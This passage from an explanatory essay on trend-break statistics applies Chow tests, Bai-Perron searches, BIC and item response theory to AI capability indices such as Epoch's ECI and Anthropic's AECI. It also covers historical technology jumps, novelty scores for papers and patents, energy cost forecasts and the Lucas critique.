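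One later point is not enough to fit a second line. The version of the Chow test for very short second periods instead compares that point with a forecast from the old line, which amounts to squaring a z-score. This can detect an unusual point but can't show whether the change will last.

The test also assumes that errors around the line are independent. A random walk violates this assumption because it can stay above or below its average line for years, so the test will often indicate a break where the drift never changed. For such a series, comparing the average yearly change before and after the date is safer.

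### Searching for the date

Analysts often don't know the date of a break, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. As with a search through many metrics, a break at some date will always improve the fit, even if the trend never changed.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method in 1998 for finding one or more breaks at unknown dates. It compares all the ways of dividing the record into segments of at least a minimum length, often 15% of the data, and keeps the division with the smallest sum of squared errors. It then tests whether each extra break improves the fit by more than a search would usually achieve by chance. This requires much higher cut-offs than Chow's test. In a standard case where a single coefficient may change, the 5% cut-off is about 3.8 when the date is known and roughly 8.7 when it has to be searched for.

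Another approach is to charge each model for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does this with the formula

BIC = n ln(S / n) + p ln n

where S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of quantities the analyst had to estimate. Lower is better. A break adds at least two quantities, the new slope and the date, and the analyst should accept it only if the better fit outweighs the charge for both.

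### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The ECI uses item response theory, a method that test makers developed to compare people who sat different exams. Each AI model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's steepness determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

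The method measures a model best on benchmarks where it scores near 50%. Under the formula, a question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time gives only about a fifth as much information about its ability as one it answers correctly half the time. Most existing benchmarks are often easy for new record-holding models, so the ability scores that matter most for detecting a break tend to be uncertain.

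### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI searched for a break in the ECI using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted the trend to the 17 models that set a new high score, using two straight lines that had to meet at the breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

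With 17 points, BIC adds a penalty of 2 × ln 17 = 5.7 for the second slope and the date of the break. The better fit lowered BIC by about 9.1, so the net drop was 3.4, from 50.4 to 47.0. If both models seemed equally likely beforehand, this gives odds of nearly six to one for the break, which is moderate evidence. But the penalty counts the date as one ordinary parameter, even though searching 5,000 dates gives the model a lot of freedom. Counting the date twice would shrink the difference in BIC to about 0.6, which barely favors the break.

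Epoch repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The two-line fit had the better BIC in about 80% of them. The middle 90% of slope ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the middle 90% of break dates from March 2023 to August 2024. The data are therefore much better evidence of a speed-up than of its exact size or date.

This first analysis compared the two lines only with a single straight line, so it couldn't show whether progress had sped up once or was speeding up continuously. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. Three of the curves used straight lines:

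- one line for all models
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break, which BIC could accept or reject

The other five were a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, all of which allow progress to keep accelerating.

Epoch used hindcasts to choose between the curves. It fitted each curve to the early data, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured the curve's errors on models released in the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that is too flexible tends to fail this test, even without an explicit penalty for flexibility, because it fits chance patterns in the early data that don't recur.

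On three of the metrics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the bending curves fit about as well on individual metrics, so Epoch could not estimate the growth rate precisely. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, since nobody fitting curves in June 2024 could have drawn one for reasoning models before any company had released such a model.

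In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two lines to the ECI with more data and found that non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie close to a straight line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around it. This looks like a lasting change of slope in 2024, with no clear sign of further acceleration since.

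The separate lines may also explain why the first analysis put the break as early as April 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, just after the range of likely break dates ends. On that day Epoch's reasoning line is at 137.3 and its non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a difference of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The first analysis used two lines that have to meet, which can't reproduce a sudden jump, so the best fit puts the bend some months before it.

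### The metric that did not speed up

WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for each task, with no outside tools. A single straight line best predicted models' scores. Epoch cautions that it had only about one year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a break even if one had happened.

A change of trend is much harder to detect when the earlier record is short. If models arrive at a steady pace and scatter evenly around a line, the uncertainty of the line's slope is inversely proportional to the record's length raised to the power of 1.5. The ECI data in the same study begin about two and a half years before reasoning models, so, all else being equal, WeirdML's earlier slope is about 2.5<sup>1.5</sup>, or four, times as uncertain as the ECI's. Progress on WeirdML might have sped up considerably without Epoch being able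 to tell.

### What might have caused it

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but several things changed over the same few months. Developers let models use more computing power when answering and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Their models also began to write out intermediate steps. A break test can't separate causes that appeared together, especially when it can only date the change to within a window of more than a year.

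The three metrics that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically, so these fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch notes that recent training of this kind has not focused on WeirdML's restricted setup. This pattern fits the idea that reinforcement learning was an important cause of the acceleration, and it suggests that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. The sharper new benchmarks that Lewis described could also account for part of the measured speed-up.

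### Claude Mythos Preview

The question arose again in April 2026 with a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the company's own version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ones. Anthropic based the trend only on its own models that had beaten all its earlier ones.

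Anthropic then fitted two lines, placing the break between them at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

The second ratio is so high because Mythos Preview is the only model after the break. Anthropic announced it only 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, so each extra point on its score adds about six points a year to the later slope and nearly 0.4 to the ratio. The ratio depends just as much on the announcement date, and would have been about 2.9 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later. Announcement dates are partly business decisions, and Anthropic had been using an early version of the model internally since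 24 February.

A minimum segment length would prevent this. The trend had nine models including Mythos Preview, so a minimum of 15% per segment would require at least two models on each side of the break and would exclude the 4.3 figure. The 1.86 figure would still be allowed, but it is fragile because only two models come after the break.

### Two checks on the bend

To test how much the scores depend on the choice of benchmarks, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and drew error bars covering the middle 95% of the results. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

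Even these error bars are probably too narrow to be read as ordinary confidence intervals. Any two random selections of 80% share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with a fresh set. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the data gives only half the usual standard error. If the AECI behaves similarly, the bars should be about twice as wide. Resampling also can't correct a bias shared by the whole collection. Anthropic called the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and said that a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down the model's strengths.

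Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis. For each earlier release, it rebuilt the whole index with only the data available on that date and checked whether the new model seemed to break the trend. The last point in a series can look unusual just because later scores haven't yet corrected the index. If every Anthropic model had looked like a break when it came out, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic explained why it ran this check but did not state the result, so readers can't use it to estimate how often the method gives false alarms.

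In the first AECI chart, Anthropic also set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. It used the October 2024 version instead of the June one. If this mistake only shifted or stretched the scale, the 1.86 and 4.3 would be unchanged, because they are ratios of two slopes. But the number of points per year could change, which may partly explain why Anthropic's next system card gave a lower figure for the earlier trend.

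### From a ratio to a gap

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card corrected the scale and reported how far each model was from the old trend, a straight line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it.

At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points equal about five months of progress, and 1.0 point equals less than a month. These figures are easier to interpret than the slope ratios because they don't depend on where the analyst puts the break or on the number of days between two announcements.

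The rarity of a 5.8-point gap depends on how widely models usually scatter around the line. For a forecast from a fitted line, the standard deviation of the error is

s √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄)²)

where s is the scatter, t is the date of the forecast, and t̄ is the average date of the n models behind the line. For eight evenly spaced models and a forecast one step ahead, it is 1.27 times the scatter. Fitting the line uses up two degrees of freedom, so the rarity should come from a Student's t distribution with six. The table shows the effect of these corrections for three possible amounts of scatter. The first, 1.2 points, is the scatter of the reasoning models in Epoch's public index.

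| Scatter around the line | Simple z-score | Rarity on a normal curve | Corrected score | Rarity on Student's t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 points | 4.8 | 1 in 1.5 million | 3.8 | 1 in 230 |
| 2 points | 2.9 | 1 in 540 | 2.3 | 1 in 32 |
| 3 points | 1.9 | 1 in 38 | 1.5 | 1 in 11 |

Eight models are too few to show which row is right. If their measured scatter were 1.2, the true scatter could plausibly be anything from about 0.8 to 2.6. Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain. The intervals Anthropic published for its next two top models imply a measurement error of about two points each. Adding an error of that size to the first row reduces the corrected score to about 2.3, or a chance of roughly one in 30. That would be a notable result for a forecast made in advance, but several companies release models every few months, and one of them should occasionally be this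 far above its trend by chance.

A separate metric could have helped to tell an outlier from a lasting change of trend. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the close relationship between ECI and time horizon to predict a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 hours for Opus 4.7. But the longest of METR's tasks takes people 30 hours and very few take more than 16, so METR could not reliably check such a large difference.

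### What Opus 4.7 could and could not settle

Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old line, but this doesn't show that Mythos Preview was an outlier, because Opus 4.7 wasn't its successor. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos, which it had withheld. A company that sells several sizes of model can have a separate trend for each size.

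*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, says Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model and Anthropic had probably evaluated it after a longer delay than usual. If so, moving to a larger size would shift the level of the company's best model, while the Opus line continued as before. Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show how the next large model would perform.

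In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic recalculated the scores on a smaller set of 11 benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 158.3, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. Opus 4.8 didn't set a new record, so the slope ratios stayed the same. Mythos Preview's 4.2-point lead over Opus 4.7 is roughly the same as in the previous card, so the lead at least persisted when the benchmarks changed.

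In July 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5 (157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as another change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

These scores allow a rough test of the three possibilities. If Mythos Preview's score of 158.3 was 5.8 points above the old trend line, the line stood at 152.5 in early April and would have reached about 156.5 when Opus 5 came out in late July.

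| If Mythos Preview was | Expected gap above the old line in late July |
| --- | --- |
| An outlier | 0 |
| A shift in level | 5.8 |
| A change in slope by a factor of 1.86 | about 9 |
| A change in slope by a factor of 4.3 | about 19 |

Opus 5 was about 5.6 points above the line, with an interval of 1.5 to 10.8. By the same calculation, Mythos 5 was about 6.4 points above it in June. A shift in level fits both results best. They count strongly against the ratio of 4.3 but are compatible with a slope that nearly doubled. The evidence against an outlier is also weaker than the intervals suggest, because Anthropic refits the whole index for each system card and the starting value of 158.3 came from only 11 benchmarks.

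Anthropic's departure from its own trend looks more like catching up when its models are compared with the public ECI trend line, which follows the best model from any company. Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below that line when it came out, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were each nearly 4 below. Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card with Mythos 5, was half a point above the line in June. Its score of 162.5 was close to the middle of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record on its release day, which ran from 158.9 to 166.9. Epoch's September data had no score for Mythos Preview.

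## Does a large deviation predict what comes next?

In April 2026, Mythos Preview opened a lead over the old trend, and Anthropic's later models had kept most of it by July. A forecaster in April had to guess whether that lead would last, based on how they thought the technology advances.

In one model, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, and each new product lands a little above or below it. The invented lamp's jump in year 6 was luck under this model, and its successors should fall back to the trend. In the other model, each advance builds on the last, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, and the lamp's successors should stay half a doubling ahead of the old trend.

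The two models give different dates for later milestones. On the old trend, the lamp reaches ten doublings in year 10. If the trend is fixed, the jump in year 6 doesn't change that date. If gains accumulate, the lamp reaches ten doublings half a year sooner, because every later milestone comes earlier by the number of years the lamp is ahead of the old trend.

Real technologies may fall somewhere in between. If a share φ of the gap survives each year, then

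expected gap after h years = gap today × φ<sup>h</sup>

If φ is 0.75, less than a quarter of the gap remains after five years. Measurement error makes a gap shrink in both models, because this year's error doesn't carry over to next year's reading. If error makes up half the variance in the yearly surprises, a forecaster should treat only half of the gap as real. The editor in Kahneman and Tversky's example made the same kind of correction to his sales forecast.

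Records allow a rough test, because if the trend is fixed, a record should last as many years as it was ahead of the trend. The Great Eastern's length fits this prediction, since it was about 40 years ahead and other ships took 41 years to exceed it. Its tonnage was 416 years ahead, so that record should have lasted until the 2270s, but on many measures shipbuilders needed only about 40 years to surpass the ship.

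### Do jumps come in series?

AI Impacts wanted to know whether a trend that has jumped once is more likely to jump again. Of its 20 trends with a jump of at least ten years, 14 had two or more. Some trends would have several jumps by chance, so this count alone doesn't show how strongly jumps cluster within trends.

If the jumps fell on the 38 trends at random, with an average of λ per trend, the share of trends with no jump would be e<sup>−λ</sup>. Since 18 of the 38 had none, λ would be about 0.75, and about a third of the trends with any jump would have at least two. The table shows the same calculation for the other kinds of jump.

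| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Of these, trends with two or more | Share expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10 years | 20 | 14 (70%) | 33% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 10 (67%) | 23% |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 16 | 4 (25%) | 25% |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 12 | 2 (17%) | 18% |

Robust jumps repeat about as often as they would by chance. The clustering comes from the doubtful jumps, many of which are in a few slow or patchy records. The evidence is limited, though, because with two trends in 12, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. AI Impacts' method can also miss a second jump, because the first may raise the past rate to which the second is compared.

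AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps make up 1.4% of new data points in the average trend, but 4.9% in the average trend that has at least one. The 4.9% is not the chance of another jump, because it includes the jump that put each trend in the group. Leaving out the 26 of 38 trends without such a jump roughly triples the average, even if no jump ever leads to another.

Some individual cases suggest that one jump can lead to more. In 1986, a compound of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen put the record for the warmest superconductor 26 years ahead of trend. Two other copper oxides produced jumps of 140 years and 10 years in 1987. Balloons twice put the altitude record more than a thousand years ahead of trend, in 1784 and 1803, and the V-2 rocket produced two smaller jumps in 1942 and 1944.

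In each of these cases, someone had found a new method that still had plenty of room for improvement. Only one of the seven jumps counts as both large and robust, so the pattern doesn't show up in the last row of the table. But anyone looking back through 38 trends could find a few such runs, and these runs don't show how often a new method leads nowhere.

### When the growth rate changes too

Both basic models assume that the old growth rate returns after a jump. AI Impacts noted four records in which the rate changed at about the time of a notable development.

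| Record | Development | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmest superconductor | YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Airspeed | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Land speed | First jet-propelled vehicle | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Books produced | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |

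A forecaster who expected the old rate to return would have been badly wrong in all four cases. But AI Impacts mentions these cases because they stand out, so they can't show how often a change of rate follows a jump.

The land speed record also shows that a deviation can be a late signal. The first jet-propelled vehicle did not produce a ten-year jump, but later ones did, so someone who followed engine design would have had earlier warning than someone who waited for a point far above the trend.

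A faster rate does not necessarily last, either. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation stopped at about 2,200 mph (3,500 km/h), and nobody had enough reason to pay for another. At 129 mph a year, the record would have risen by about 2,600 mph between 1956 and 1976, which is more than the record that still stands.

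### Describing a trend and predicting it

The "after" rates in the table come from data that nobody had at the time of the jump. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020) distinguishes two questions that came up while he worked on AI Impacts' study: how progress happened, and how well a forecaster would have done at the time. The two questions usually have the same answer when a clear trend led up to a jump, but Korzekwa gives three kinds of case in which the answers differ.

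Sometimes later data clarify a trend that was ambiguous. When aeroplanes arrived, nobody could tell whether the speed of steamships was growing linearly or exponentially. Later crossings showed that it was linear, so in hindsight the first non-stop flight was 351 years ahead of the trend. A forecaster who had reasonably assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by substantially fewer years.

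Modern researchers may also have more information than anyone had then. Builders in different parts of the world set records for bridges and tall structures, and probably nobody knew of them all. Governments kept some facts secret, and Korzekwa thinks it plausible that nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes.

In the third kind of case, details known at the time matter more than the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked extremely badly, while the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. A sensible forecaster in 1860 would have asked how soon someone would fund another attempt and get a normal cable working. Extrapolating from the Atlantic speed record would have helped little, although AI Impacts was right to draw a trend line through it to describe what happened.

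AI Impacts focused on description because, according to Korzekwa, descriptions are easier for other researchers to reuse, make technologies easier to compare, and don't require anyone to guess what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. However, its jump sizes are not the errors that real forecasters would have made. To test whether a deviation predicts anything, researchers need scores or forecasts that use only information available at the time.

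### Scoring new ideas against old combinations

Scientific papers and patents offer millions of cases, and researchers can score each one soon after it appears. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, did this for 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of works in a paper's reference list and noted which two journals had published them. They counted how often each pair of journals occurred that year, then had a computer shuffle the citations between papers to see how often the pair would occur by chance. The shuffling kept the number of citations to and from each paper the same. The score for a pair of journals is

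z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Journal pairs with positive scores are conventional, and those with negative scores are unusual. In 1980, *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

These z-scores are useful mainly for ranking papers against one another, because they don't measure rarity as the lamp's did. Scientists don't choose references at random, so almost every paper is far from the shuffled version. Half of all papers from the 1990s had a median score above 99.5, which would be extremely improbable on a normal curve.

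Uzzi and colleagues called a paper conventional if its median score was in the upper half of all papers. They said it had some novelty if its 10th percentile score, which reflects its more unusual pairs, was below zero. A hit was a paper in the top 5% by citations over eight years. *SciSciNet*, a paper describing an open database for research on science, repeated the analysis for papers from 1950 to 2000 with slightly different definitions, counting citations over ten years.

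| Type of paper | Hit rate, Uzzi and colleagues | Hit rate, SciSciNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional, with some novelty | 9.11% | 7.32% |
| Conventional, without novelty | 5.82% | 4.18% |
| Less conventional, with some novelty | 5.33% | 6.48% |
| Less conventional, without novelty | 2.05% | 3.55% |

In both analyses, papers that mostly made familiar combinations but included a few unusual ones had the highest hit rate. But the ratio between the best and worst groups' hit rates fell from 4.4 in the original to 2.1 in the repeat, and the two middle groups swapped ranks. Even in the original, only about 9% of papers in the best group were hits. That group contained 6.7% of all papers and about 12% of the hits, so a funder who backed only those papers would have missed most hits.

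The score may not capture what experts mean by novelty either. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances* (2026) compared it with experts' tags on papers. The score performed poorly, and papers tagged "New Finding" tended to score as less novel. The study was introducing a rival measure, which did better.

### A model of what scientists will do next

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) used a standard closer to a forecaster's. They trained a model on earlier years to predict which combinations of keywords, and of cited journals, would appear in the following year's papers. A paper was surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. The model usually distinguished real combinations from random ones, with at least 95% accuracy for keywords, so a surprising paper did depart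 from what scientists normally do.

Nearly half of the most surprising biomedical papers reached the top 10% by citations, about five times the rate for a random paper. Among 6.5 million American patents, the most surprising were only twice as likely as a random patent to be hits. The kind of surprise that accompanies success also depends on how success is defined. Unusual combinations of journals predicted citations better than unusual combinations of keywords, but papers that won Nobel Prizes had unusual keywords and cited a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper.

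Studies of published work leave out ideas that failed before publication, so they can't show how likely a surprising project is to succeed. Peer review doesn't seem to be the main filter, since *Is novel research worth doing?* found little relationship between novelty and reviewers' recommendations for submissions to 49 journals. Researchers may still abandon their most unusual projects before submitting them. Most papers also aren't extreme cases, and for them the effect of novelty on citations can be small. In *The Rise of Health Economics*, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty was associated with only 3.8% more citations.

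Every patent carries codes for the technologies it uses. *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* (Kim, Cerigo and colleagues, 2016) used unusual pairs of codes to predict which patents would have more impact. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (Yousef, Ye and Cheng, 2026) shows why good predictions of this kind need checking. It examined 201,710 pairs of codes that first appeared together between 2002 and 2022, grouped the pairs by how later patents reused them, and tried to predict each pair's group from seven facts available in its first year.

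Yousef and colleagues' predictions scored 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But predictions based on the calendar year alone scored 0.874, so about nine-tenths of the improvement over guessing came from knowing when a pair appeared. They attribute this mainly to changes over time in what people patented. They also cite earlier work showing that highly novel ideas often take years to be recognized, and that later citations identify important inventions better than initial novelty does, though those citations arrive too late to help forecasters.

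Searching for surprising pairs produces false alarms, just as searching through many metrics does. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) counts a new pair of patent codes as an innovation only if it occurs much more often than chance would predict. Its 2011–2015 data had about 20 million possible pairs, so even a threshold that a pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding at random would let through about 200 meaningless pairs.

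### Energy forecasts that people checked

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019 with forecasts starting from various earlier years. Some forecasts were experts' estimates. Others were extrapolated from past costs, assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage every year (Moore's law) or every time total production doubles (Wright's law).

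Extrapolation did better overall. Its ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and its central estimates were closer. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also reports that experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside the stated ranges.

The direction of the errors is more relevant to what follows a deviation. For almost all the technologies, every method predicted less progress than occurred. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and social and market forces changed the structure of the energy sector. The unusually fast progress continued, and *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many recent projections for solar panels and batteries have still been too pessimistic.

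However, six energy technologies in one period are not six independent tests. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, study co-author Laura Diaz Anadon says that the technologies are correlated and that more research is needed. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts covered many more technologies and erred slightly in the other direction at long horizons.

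Experts may do better when the question is about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. These ratings help forecasters choose a reference class of similarly complex technologies, whose record they use to estimate how fast the design's cost will fall. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%.

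### An S-curve fitted too early

Every fast trend eventually slows down, which makes it tempting to predict a slowdown. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists forecasters who expected one too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and solar forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to stall. The essay puts a paper about METR's time horizons first on its list.

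In that paper, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, questioned METR's conclusion that the horizons grow exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models:

h = γ / (1 + e<sup>−(δ₁d + δ₂)</sup>)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the curve's steepness and position. Growth on this curve speeds up until an inflection point, then slows. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper, and argued that a plateau was plausible.

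The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Much of this advantage comes from the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the few recent models with long horizons dominated the fit. METR had fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the curve on the data used to fit it.

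Their data ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR measured at about 12 hours. An S-curve of this form levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. For Opus 4.6 to lie on the curve, the horizon in June 2025 would have had to be at least six hours, but even in November, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was less than five hours.

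This counts against that particular curve more than against a plateau in general. Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which basic ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so we can't tell from early 2026 results which fits better. They had also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

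*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s)

The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend about seven years old. The chance that it ends within another two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. This rule doesn't assume that a trend will bend just because someone has started to analyse it, but the result depends on the starting date. Dating the trend from the 2024 acceleration instead gives a 50% chance.

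### From one jump to an 87-hour horizon

A forecaster can also go wrong by extending the latest jump. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one commentator used its higher slope ratio, about 4.3, to estimate the model's time horizon. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace equal about 8.6 months of earlier progress. If the horizon doubles every three months, that is 2.86 doublings. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, the estimate was

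12 × 2<sup>2.86</sup> ≈ 87 hours

The answer depends heavily on using the slope ratio. The commentator also read a gain of about eight points from Anthropic's chart, which equals only about six months of progress at the earlier rate. Six months would be two doublings, which would put the horizon at 48 hours. Without acceleration, two months of progress would have taken the horizon to 19 hours.

The commentator then calculated that if the horizon doubled every month from there, it would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The commentator explicitly presented this as a hypothetical and thought the jump was probably an outlier.

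METR measured Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour estimate is well outside that interval, but METR had few tasks long enough to test it, so the result is weaker evidence against 87 hours than the interval suggests. Both 19 and 48 hours are inside the interval, so the measurement can't show whether progress in time horizons had sped up at all.

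## Do past trends remain a guide when the process behind them changes?

All the measures of a gap described so far assume that the process that produced the old data still operates. If it doesn't, a gap with a z-score of 5 may be ordinary under the new process, and the high score shows only that the assumption failed.

The invented lamp's jump in year 6 could have come from luck or from a new process. Suppose laboratories find a new way of making lamps in one year out of 50, and half of these changes produce a jump at least that large. Over 10,000 years, there would be 200 changes, and 100 of them would produce such a jump. In the other 9,800 years, luck would produce such a jump in about one year in 24, or 408 times. A new process would therefore account for about 20% of the jumps. If luck produced such a jump in only one year in 160, a new process would account for 62%. The higher the z-score,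 the less likely it is that the jump was a rare event under the old process.

These percentages depend on how often lamp-making changes, which nobody can learn from a single lamp's record. A process can also change well before the change appears in the metric. Aeroplanes flew for 16 years before one broke the record for crossing the Atlantic.

### The Lucas critique and stationarity

The economist Robert Lucas published the best-known version of this objection in 1976. Governments were using statistical models of past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the patterns in those data depended on how people had responded to the old policies. For example, unemployment had often been lower in years when inflation was higher. But a government couldn't rely on this pattern to create jobs by raising inflation, because workers and firms would come to expect higher inflation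 and build it into wages and prices.

The Lucas critique also applies to reference class forecasting. If every rail budget includes an extra 57% because past projects overran, managers may find ways to spend the extra money, and past overruns will no longer be a good guide to new ones.

A process can change even if nobody reacts to the forecast. Engineers who plan dams and flood defences have traditionally assumed stationarity, meaning that rainfall and river flow vary from year to year but the odds of each level stay the same. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued in *Stationarity is dead* (2008) that climate change had made this assumption untenable. The world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades.

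Suppose a town builds a wall that only a once-in-a-century flood would overtop. If the odds stay the same, the chance of at least one such flood in 50 years is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. If the climate changes so that a flood of that size comes every 25 years on average, the chance is 87%. A longer record of the river would not have helped, because the extra years would also come from the old climate.

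Some hydrologists replied that a forecaster who gives up stationarity needs a reliable rule for how the odds change, and that a bad rule can be worse than the old average. Lucas's remedy was to build models on things that a new policy would not change, such as people's preferences. Forecasters of technology have looked for similarly stable relationships.

### Trends that follow production instead of time

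One candidate is Wright's law, or the experience curve, which ties costs to total production. Lafond and colleagues write it in terms of yearly changes:

change in log cost = ω × change in log total production + shock

If the relationship between cost and total production is the stable one, faster production will make costs fall faster than their past trend over time, but the experience curve will still hold. Suppose a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production has been doubling every four years. A government then places large orders, and total production doubles in each of the next two years. These two doublings reduce the cost by 36%, whereas the old trend over time predicted a fall of 11%.

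The product is still exactly on trend relative to production, but it is now six years ahead of its trend over time, because it made eight years of progress at the earlier rate in only two. If there were ten past yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.05, the z-score for this departure from the time trend would be 4.3.

Forecasters often can't tell from past data which relationship is stable. If production grows at a constant rate, Wright's law and a simple trend over time give identical forecasts. Total production grew fairly smoothly for most of the 51 products and technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, which helps explain why the two methods had similar errors. Forecasters can distinguish the two methods only with data from periods when production growth varied a lot.

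Wright's law is also least precise when production speeds up, which is when a forecaster most needs it. In Lafond and colleagues' model with independent shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + F² / P)

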